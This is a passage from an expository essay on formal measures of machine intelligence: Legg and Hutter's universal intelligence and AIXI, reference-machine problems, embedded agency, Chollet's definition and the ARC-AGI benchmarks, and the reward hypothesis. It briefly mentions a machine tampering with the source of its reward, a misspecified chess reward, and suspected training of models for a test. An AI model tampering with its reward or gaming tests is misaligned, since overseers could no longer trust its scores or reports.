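DeepMind's mission and the measure both emphasize generality, but this does not show that the formula influenced what the company built. The DeepMind podcast episode *The road to AGI* lists the 2007 paper as further reading, which suggests only that the company considered it useful background.

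Legg told Patel that the work had clarified for him that intelligence means performing well across many domains. He also used AIXI to explain the progress of language models. AIXI is an ideal sequence predictor with search and a reinforcement signal added, and large language models are extremely good sequence predictors. On this view, their developers had already solved much of the problem of building a general agent and could solve the rest by extending the models.

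Legg no longer uses universal intelligence as his standard for AGI. In 2023 he defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people typically can. In a later interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he called this level "minimal AGI" and reserved "full AGI" for systems that cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

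Legg explained the change to Patel by pointing to the reference machine. The choice of machine affects how much each environment counts, and no choice is uniquely correct mathematically. He suggested choosing one that emphasises the kinds of environment people live in.

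## Whether universal intelligence is objective and usable

Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation so that it would not favour any culture or species. They still had to choose a reference machine, and researchers took several more years to work out how much that choice matters.

### How a new machine changes the ranking

In the earlier example with environments of 2, 3 and 5 bits, a generalist beat a specialist by 0.24 to 0.07. Suppose somebody builds a new reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces the specialist's best environment. To run any program from the old machine, the user types two zeros in front of it. The complexities are now 4, 5 and 1 bits, and the specialist wins:

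| | 4 bits | 5 bits | 1 bit | Universal intelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/2 | |
| Specialist's expected reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Generalist's expected reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The agents and the environments are the same as before. Only the machine has changed.

Switching machines can change complexities only by up to a fixed limit, which is enough to keep prediction reliable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, switching machines adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence is. An intelligence score is more sensitive to the choice of machine because each bit of difference in an environment's complexity doubles or halves its weight. The specialist's best environment became four bits simpler, so its weight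 rose 16-fold.

Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that somebody could favour any environment in this way. The more zeros the user has to type, the less the other environments count. With ten zeros, they can together add at most 1/1024 to the score, so an agent's universal intelligence is almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment. If that environment were chess, a program that always won would have nearly the highest possible score, even if it could do nothing else.

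### AIXI on a badly chosen machine

A poorly chosen reference machine can distort AIXI's score and also make AIXI act badly, because AIXI's starting probabilities for environments, called its prior, use the same weights as the score.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". They take any computable policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from the policy, the reward is zero forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a probability of about 99%.

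Suppose the left button earns 2% of the maximum reward and the right button would actually earn all of it. AIXI calculates that pressing the right button has about a 99% chance of leading to permanent zero reward, so its expected value is at most about 1% of the maximum. AIXI therefore presses the left button forever. It never discovers its mistake, because the normal world and the punishing one look identical to an agent that only presses left.

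A policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and the rest incorrectly earns a third of the available reward. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI would stick to this policy and do worse than an agent that guesses at random. The threat of punishment for deviating only works on an agent that cares about future rewards. If AIXI considers only the next reward, it predicts sequences well on any universal Turing machine.

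The choice of reference machine can also make an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent to everything. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that randomly scrambles each action before the environment receives it, so pressing left is equally likely to register as left or right. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any action.

The choice of reference machine can move an agent's score to almost any value. An AIXI agent built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. Someone could also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, giving 99.9% of the weight to an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and gives full reward otherwise. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, and any agent with a different first action would score at least 0.999. Any computable policy,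 including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

### Why Pareto optimality excludes nothing

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy can still do badly in the world people live in. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, even though Google's driving software would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

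Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the standard cannot separate good policies from bad ones. In the Two Coins Game, a player who always guesses that there will be no heads does badly with fair coins, but nobody can beat that player if both coins have tails on each side. The general proof is similar. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, there must be a situation in which the two act differently. Some computable environment leads both of them to that situation, then gives the policy full reward forever and the rival none. The rival therefore does worse in at least one environment, so the original policy is Pareto optimal.

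Hutter also defined a stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, which weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. Leike explained in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a policy meets this standard exactly when it has the highest universal intelligence, so the standard depends on the reference machine too.

### Looking for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived. For example, the one that makes AIXI indifferent has no programs shorter than the number of rounds in the agent's lifetime. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents.

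Specifying what makes a machine natural is harder. One proposal accepts a machine only if it and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. Based on their figures, the test also seems too lenient. The dogmatic machine in the button example needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. A simulation in the other direction has to describe the standard machine and the policy, and both descriptions can be short. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a natural machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but proved that his method does not give an answer.

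People could instead agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a shared minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because they expect others to do the same. Researchers could still write programs in their preferred languages and translate them for the shared machine. This convention would make scores comparable, as the metre does for lengths. But unlike a change of units, which keeps lengths in the same order, a change of machine can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

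Legg and Veness thought that AIXI would score well on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. Leike and Hutter's later result is a problem for this reply, because a dogmatic AIXI might not try anything new during training either. Legg and Veness also expected the choice of machine to matter for weaker agents. A machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one like Prolog would favour those that are easy to describe with logical rules.

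*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, says that the choice of machine may matter in practice and suggests training a system on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This is close to Legg's 2023 suggestion of favouring environments like the ones people live in. The report's approach would produce a more useful score, but somebody would have to decide which sources are interesting, and the measure was supposed to avoid such decisions.

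Some results about AIXI do hold on every machine. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, though not of those it never tries. A stronger standard is weak asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward to shrink to zero in every computable environment. AIXI does not meet this standard, but BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed to explore more, does.

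Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard either. BayesExp has to try actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a pit it cannot leave, because it then gets the best reward still available, even if that reward is zero.

### No free lunch

If every possible environment counted equally, all agents would score the same. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a result of this kind for search algorithms in 1997, the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a player has to predict three coin tosses, and all eight possible sequences have equal weight. Two of them start with two heads, and one of these ends in heads and the other in tails, so the first two tosses don't help the player predict the third. The same is true after any other start, so every method of guessing is right half the time on average.

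Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch theorem for agents. He considered finite environments that never repeat a state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Each environment has a twin that is identical except for the reward at one point. The agent reaches that point at most once, so it cannot learn in advance which twin it is in. Every agent therefore gets the same score, the unweighted average of the possible rewards. Hibbard argued that the physical universe also never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. He concluded that a useful measure must give more weight to environments whose past helps to predict their future.

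Legg and Hutter do this by giving simple environments more weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defend this approach in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, arguing that a general bias towards simplicity allows an algorithm to succeed in all interesting domains. They are responding to people who cite the theorem to argue that every successful algorithm needs specialised knowledge of its subject. Their argument is a good answer to the theorem, since equal weighting treats the world as mostly noise, and the success of science suggests that it is not. But it does not settle which simple patterns should count most, which still depends on the reference machine.

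Hibbard also questioned whether Occam's razor applies here. It is a reason to prefer simple answers, but the environments in an intelligence test are the questions, and longer programs tend to be harder. Harder questions should arguably count more, but the weights must eventually shrink if there are infinitely many environments. Hibbard therefore proposed a finite set of programs with a minimum and maximum length, written in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers. The minimum would stop a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The numbers would make the environments more like the physical world, where similar actions often have similar results.

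### Two working tests

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their software generates random programs in an extended version of BF, a language with eight symbols, and uses each program as an environment. The agent plays for a fixed number of rounds and receives rewards between −100 and 100. Its AIQ is its average reward across the programs. The test doesn't require calculating Kolmogorov complexity, because random generation is more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one.

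Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all, so the test discards programs that exceed 1,000 computing steps in a round. It also runs each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores an AIQ of zero.

Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, and an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest, but it learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs.

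The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols or the order of the program's outputs. This is some evidence that natural machines give sensible scores, but all the variants were based on BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledged having only one data point. Their environments were also unlike most tasks people care about. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many of those with around 30 looked incomprehensible to them.

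In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test meant to work for any animal or machine, however fast or slow. They called it an anytime test because an examiner could stop it at any time and get an approximate score, which would become more accurate with more time. The test adjusts its difficulty to the examinee and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also required environments to respond quickly and to give a random agent an expected score of zero.

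Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version on Q-learning and on 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department. This version was not adaptive and ignored speed. Each examinee made 350 moves across seven exercises, which ranged in size from three cells to nine. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved in repeating patterns and left rewards and penalties in the cells they visited. The examinees had to work out which was which and where Good would go next. The characters appeared as meaningless symbols so that people would not have an advantage.

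On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial had too few people to show that the two were equally good. The researchers had also tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and used the best one. Even so, a good test of general intelligence should easily distinguish a university lecturer from a simple learning algorithm. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was probably not general enough.

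Legg and Veness blamed the simplified environments, whose random patterns suit algorithms. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the distribution itself, because favouring short programs produces mostly simple patterns, with little opportunity to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other agents. They wanted a distribution that gave more weight to both. If they are right, a more faithful approximation of Legg and Hutter's formula would not solve the problem.

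### Agents inside their environments

In the formula, the agent and the environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. But a robot's environment can change the robot itself. If it drives into a river, the water may destroy its processor, and an engineer can rewrite its program. The formula cannot represent either event as a change to the agent, because the policy it scores stays fixed whatever the environment does. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a machine might tamper with the source of its reward.

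AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. None of its hypotheses can include an exact copy of itself, so it cannot correctly model a game against another AIXI.

According to Wyeth and Hutter, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of embedding in 2012. In the most extreme case, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the computer that runs the environment, and the environment can overwrite those bits. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. It is also unclear what to score once the environment has changed some of the agent's bits.

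Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 work on embedded agency influenced a different approach, in which the agent models itself as part of the world. The most direct way to do this with AIXI is to have it predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter applied this idea to a simple environment, where action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing, and proved that for some sequences of actions the predictor never reliably learns this rule. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and rescaling them to add up to 1 fixes the problem for every environment without chance. The failure may also never arise in practice, because it requires a specially chosen sequence of actions that the agent might not take.

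A more ambitious repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. If a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts, neither yes nor no can be correct. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes the program equally likely to output either number. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can be one of the things it reasons about. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a predictor of this kind also learns partial rules like the one in Wyeth and Hutter's example, including rules that involve chance.

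*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to design agents that consider whole universes, each containing the agent and everything around it. In principle, such a universe could include the river and its effects on the robot. But the theory still assumes unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter make the same criticism of the earlier reflective AIXI, and add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

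Embedding also changes which action counts as best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agent, playing against an exact copy of itself, treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperates. In standard game theory, defecting is the rational choice because it has no effect on what the copy does. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. A universal intelligence score for embedded agents would therefore depend on a theory of rational choice as well as a reference machine.

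## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

AIXI has unlimited computation and starts with a hypothesis for every computable world. Pei Wang thinks such a system would not need intelligence, because it could calculate the best action. People need intelligence because they have to act with limited knowledge and limited time to think. Wang and François Chollet both identify intelligence with how a system acquires its skills. On this view, skill at chess or translation is a product of intelligence, but a machine can have the skill without being intelligent.

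### Adapting without enough knowledge

Wang, quoted by Fletcher and Khan, defines intelligence as "the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its ..." when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. By "insufficient" he means that the system has limited memory and speed, that new tasks can arrive at any moment with deadlines, and that some of them will concern things the system knows little about. By this definition, a program that sorts lists of names has no intelligence, however fast it is. Its programmer gave it a method that covers every possible list, so it does not face these conditions, and it sorts the millionth list exactly as it sorted the first.

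Wang has spent decades developing a program for these conditions, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. "Non-axiomatic" means that it treats none of its beliefs about the world as certain. Each belief has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of pieces of evidence. After four white swans, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. If the fifth swan is black, the frequency falls to 0.8 but the confidence rises to 0.83. The confidence never reaches 1, so later evidence can always change the belief.

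NARS also spends more time on tasks that seem urgent or relevant. It reports the best answer it has found so far and may replace that answer later. When its memory fills up, it drops beliefs it rarely uses. It may therefore answer the same question differently on different days. Wang expects this of any system that keeps learning, though it would be a fault in a payroll program. He built NARS to learn whatever its surroundings require, so its skills at any moment depend on what it has experienced.

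The definition helps a designer decide what to build, but it gives no way to calculate which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent. Chollet's definition provides a way to do this, at least in theory.

### How developers buy skill

Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that AI researchers had been measuring skill and calling it intelligence. He objected that developers can "buy" skill, in the words of ARC Prize, a foundation he later co-founded. They can build the necessary knowledge into a program or train it on so many examples that almost every new case resembles an old one.

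A program that stores the right reply to every position in noughts and crosses never loses. On a four-by-four board it has no stored replies, while a child who learned the game that morning can still play. The program's perfect record on the ordinary board reflects the work of whoever compiled the replies, much as Block attributed the intelligence of his conversation machine to its programmers. Chollet wanted to credit a system only for handling situations that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

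### The definition term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much training it received and how much the tasks differed from that training. He defines each term precisely using Kolmogorov complexity.

The scope is the set of tasks the tester averages over. Chollet thinks a tester always has to state the scope, because no system is good at learning everything. He himself is interested in the tasks people can learn. For each task, the tester chooses the level of skill that counts as success and finds the shortest program that reaches it. This program is the task's solution, and its length is the unit for the other three terms.

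Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to specify from scratch but only 900 given the untrained system, the system's priors are 0.1.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training. Data about other subjects doesn't count, nor does data that repeats what the system already knows. But if the system fails to learn something, the same information counts again the next time it appears, so a slow learner's experience can total more than 1.

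Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training cases do not determine. The tester takes the shortest program that handles all the training cases and measures how much more information the full solution requires. If that program also handles the test, the difficulty is zero.

For one task and one course of training, leaving out a weight for the task's importance, the formula is

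intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full version weights each possible course of training by its probability and averages over the tasks in the scope.

Suppose two programs, the Veteran and the Novice, practise a two-player card game and are then tested on a four-player version. The solution is 1,000 bits long, and practising with two players leaves half of it undetermined. The Veteran's developer built in 500 bits of strategy and let it play 100,000 practice games, which supplied 1,500 bits of relevant information, much of it repeated. The Novice started with 100 bits and played 50 games, which supplied 400 bits.

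| | Veteran | Novice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skill (share of test games won) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| **Intelligence** | **0.23** | **0.70** |

The Veteran plays better, but the Novice's intelligence score is about three times as high. If the Veteran's developer had let it practise the four-player version thoroughly, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero, and so would the Veteran's score, even if it had won every game.

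Legg and Hutter would rank the Veteran higher at this game because they judge an agent by the reward it earns, regardless of what its developer built in. By Chollet's definition, two programs could make identical moves and still differ in intelligence, so a tester has to know how each program was made as well as how it plays.

*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole "sprawling intuitive notion". One speaker also asks what efficiency means here. In the formula, it means learning from little information, so a system that learned the card game from 50 deals and a year of computing would score the same as one that learned it from 50 deals and a second of computing. Wang would find that hard to accept.

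A more practical drawback is that the formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate a real system's score.

### Puzzles that hold priors and experience fixed

To get around this, Chollet created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30, and a hidden rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the first grid might show several outlined shapes, and the second might show the same shapes with the largest one filled in. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

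The puzzles limit priors to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, and limit experience to a handful of examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private, so a solver cannot prepare for a particular one. If every solver really has the same priors and experience, the bottom half of the formula is the same for all, and the most skilled solver is also the most intelligent.

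For several years, methods that worked elsewhere did poorly on the puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of them by having a computer try combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a method that briefly retrained a neural network on each puzzle reached 53.5%. Language models that answered without first reasoning step by step did badly, and still did in March 2026. The foundation considers OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before answering, the earliest language models to show any ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

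ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules. People spend about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%. The winner of that year's competition reached 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, notes that the best programs of 2025 worked by repeated refinement, proposing a solution, checking it and trying again. They could do this because each puzzle includes examples on which a program can test a proposed rule before giving an answer.

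Scores then rose very quickly. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% the following month, in a competition whose winning programs all run offline. The best team scored 91.25%.

### Suspected practice

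Chollet and his colleagues at the foundation had already responded in the spring to earlier models' high scores. They believe that leading models had in effect been trained for the test, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this for millions of puzzles. A model trained this way does not need to memorise the private puzzles, because it will have seen something close to most of them, and the generalisation difficulty falls towards zero.

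There is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores its grids as numbers that stand for colours. The ARC Prize Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is weaker evidence that practice explains the model's scores, since the public puzzles are all over the internet and would be in the training data of any model trained on web pages. Nobody outside Google knows how much of the model's success came from practice.

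The foundation also argues that a model's ability to reason depends on its knowledge of a subject, whereas a person's does not. This overstates the case for people, who also reason better about what they know. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to work out which cards they must turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers. In later versions, most succeed when a rule with the same logic is about who may drink alcohol. People do, however, seem to need far fewer examples than a model does.

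### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 in an attempt to make practice less useful. It replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

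They also checked that the games differed from one another, using an idea close to Kolmogorov complexity. If two games each take a 1,000-bit program to solve, and a single program of 1,000 bits or less can solve both, the games are probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing the same game for the first time. This penalises a program that tries everything. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. No single person necessarily solved all the games.

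Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one.

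Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher figure to the harness, the software around the model. The foundation's own results partly support this. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% as its reasoning time was raised from the medium setting to the maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 98% at every setting in that range. But the adapted setup gave the model a better memory and no knowledge of the games. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play, so the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing the model with people, though less fair for comparing it with models that ARC Prize tested only in the standard setup.

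### What the scores leave out

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, treats efficiency in actions as the same thing as efficiency in learning. The two differ whenever a player already knows something useful. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games will need fewer moves in a new one than a newcomer, but may be no quicker to learn. ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience a player gains during the game. It also leaves out computation, since only moves in the game count as actions, so the cost of producing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, about $19,000, did not affect the score.

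Most of what lowers a language model's score under Chollet's formula happens before the test begins, during training. Training counts as priors if the system under test is the finished model, and as experience if the system is the training procedure. Either way, it goes into the denominator. How much it adds depends on how much information relevant to the games the training data contains, not on the data's total size. Most web pages contain very little, so a few million practice games could add more than the rest of the internet.

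A high score on a test of skill learning can depend on much more than what a system learns during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that reached 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. During a game, the system learns only by trying a few moves and writing notes on which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Although this closely resembles learning a new skill from little experience, the system runs on a language model with 176 billion parameters, and one selected entry for each test used further training by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results to many design choices working together. In Chollet's terms, the knowledge in the model and in those choices counts as priors.

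In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 ARC puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2, and Vakde considers the puzzles still unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from little data. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-2 is almost 14 times as high. By Chollet's formula, the small network would still be more intelligent if generalisation difficulty were the same for both systems and Astra's priors and experience came to more than 14 times the network's. That is possible, but nobody has measured their priors or experience.

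So the scores are strong evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games in few moves, which no model could do in March. They don't show how intelligent it is in Chollet's sense, which outsiders can't judge without knowing what OpenAI trained it on. Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how the system works at all. He was impressed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, but thought the key question was how robust this ability would be outside the test. He expected it to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

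Mowshowitz's experience with the later model suggests that he was right to ask. ARC-AGI-3 requires players to infer the goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra does this perfectly in the adapted setup. Yet Mowshowitz finds that it has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one reviewer's judgement, but the two kinds of goal are very different. In a game, reaching the next level confirms that the player guessed correctly, whereas a user may not notice for weeks that the model solved the wrong problem.

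Goldfeder and colleagues object to Chollet's definition because he calls human intelligence general and then concedes that it is general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction. Like Chollet, they want to measure how quickly a system learns, but they would include useful tasks that people cannot learn as well as the ones they can.

When models score highly on its test, the foundation builds another. It describes the gap between AI and human learning as "definitionally a moving target", and Samuel Albanie, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded to November's results with "arc-agi-3 is dead long live arc-agi-4". Minsky's "hard problems" have a similar flaw, because they stop being hard once a program solves them. Chollet has a better defence than Minsky, because he fixes the target at human learning efficiency and changes only the test. If designers can still invent games that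 people pick up in minutes and the best models cannot, the gap is real. But designers who look only for such games will miss tasks that machines learn faster than people do.

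## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

Chollet's formula and Legg and Hutter's both need a score for how well a system does a task. Legg and Hutter also use that score to tell the agent what the task is. If some goals cannot be turned into rewards, Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, leaves them out, and a researcher who builds only reward maximisers cannot give those goals to a machine.

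In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can sensibly be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. Researchers have since worked out which goals this covers, and the answer depends mostly on how much of the past can be used to calculate the reward.

### How a goal became one number

The idea of training a machine by pleasure and pain is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In a 1948 report, Turing described a machine that makes a random, tentative choice when it has no rule to follow. A pain signal cancels these choices and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a personal history of the subject, Barto (2019) relates trial-and-error learning to the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in 1911. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat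 a response if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does.

Turing's machine had separate signals for pleasure and pain, but Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, combined the two into one quantity. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) argued that animals seek a maximum rather than a steady state. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm enough, but Klopf's animals always want more. They maximise pleasure minus pain, which he identified with electrical changes that excite or inhibit neurons. He thought this "single bidirectional dimension" was enough to analyse mental life. He reached this view partly by comparing neurons in a brain to people in a society and assuming that both are hedonists, and he admitted that this reasoning was less than rigorous.

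In the late 1970s Andrew Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's ideas were worth pursuing, and Sutton later joined as a graduate student. They found that researchers who set out to study trial and error had mostly studied error correction instead, in which a teacher supplies the right answer for each example. A reward, by contrast, only evaluates what the learner did. Barto compares its source to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing how the director should have made it. Reward is therefore convenient for setting goals, because a designer who can recognise success need not know how to achieve it.

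*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the reward hypothesis with examples. A robot learning to escape from a maze gets −1 for every step, and a chess program gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing. A robot that collects empty cans gets +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it, so its designer had to decide that one rescue cancels out three cans. In slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

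The hypothesis is only that a suitable reward exists, and a designer may still choose a bad one. The textbook warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. A reward for winning would fix this, so the failure would be the designer's mistake, not evidence against the hypothesis.

### Three claims and five axioms

The reward hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that a designer's preferences are orderly enough for a single number, utility, to represent them. The second is that utility can be divided into rewards that arrive step by step. The third, and most demanding, is that each reward can be determined by the current state and action alone, where the state describes the agent's present situation. These are called Markov rewards, and they are standard in reinforcement learning.

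Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when all three claims hold. They represent a goal as a designer's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved in the 1940s that a utility represents such preferences if they satisfy four axioms:

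1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if the designer prefers A to B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

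Once a utility exists, it is easy to divide into rewards if each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward at each step is the change in utility. If a tour is worth 10 after one day and 25 after two, the rewards are 10 and 15. The four axioms are therefore enough for a version of the reward hypothesis, but computing the rewards may require a record of the whole past.

To get Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same experience t comes before two possible futures, A and B. In terms of utility, u, the axiom requires that

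u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on t but not on the futures. An earlier experience can make a later choice matter less, but can never reverse it.

The reward follows in one step. Let B be an empty future with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A),

which is a reward for the current step plus the discounted value of everything after it. Applying the same equation to A gives the next reward, and so on. Bowling and colleagues prove that Markov rewards exist exactly when the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The discount in their theorem may vary from step to step. A plain sum, as in Sutton's wording, requires a stricter condition that makes γ(t) equal to 1 everywhere.

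They also provide an algorithm that constructs the reward from the designer's preferences. The designer must supply the exact odds at which they would be indifferent between an outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, which few people could do for a real task.

### Two states and two kinds of music

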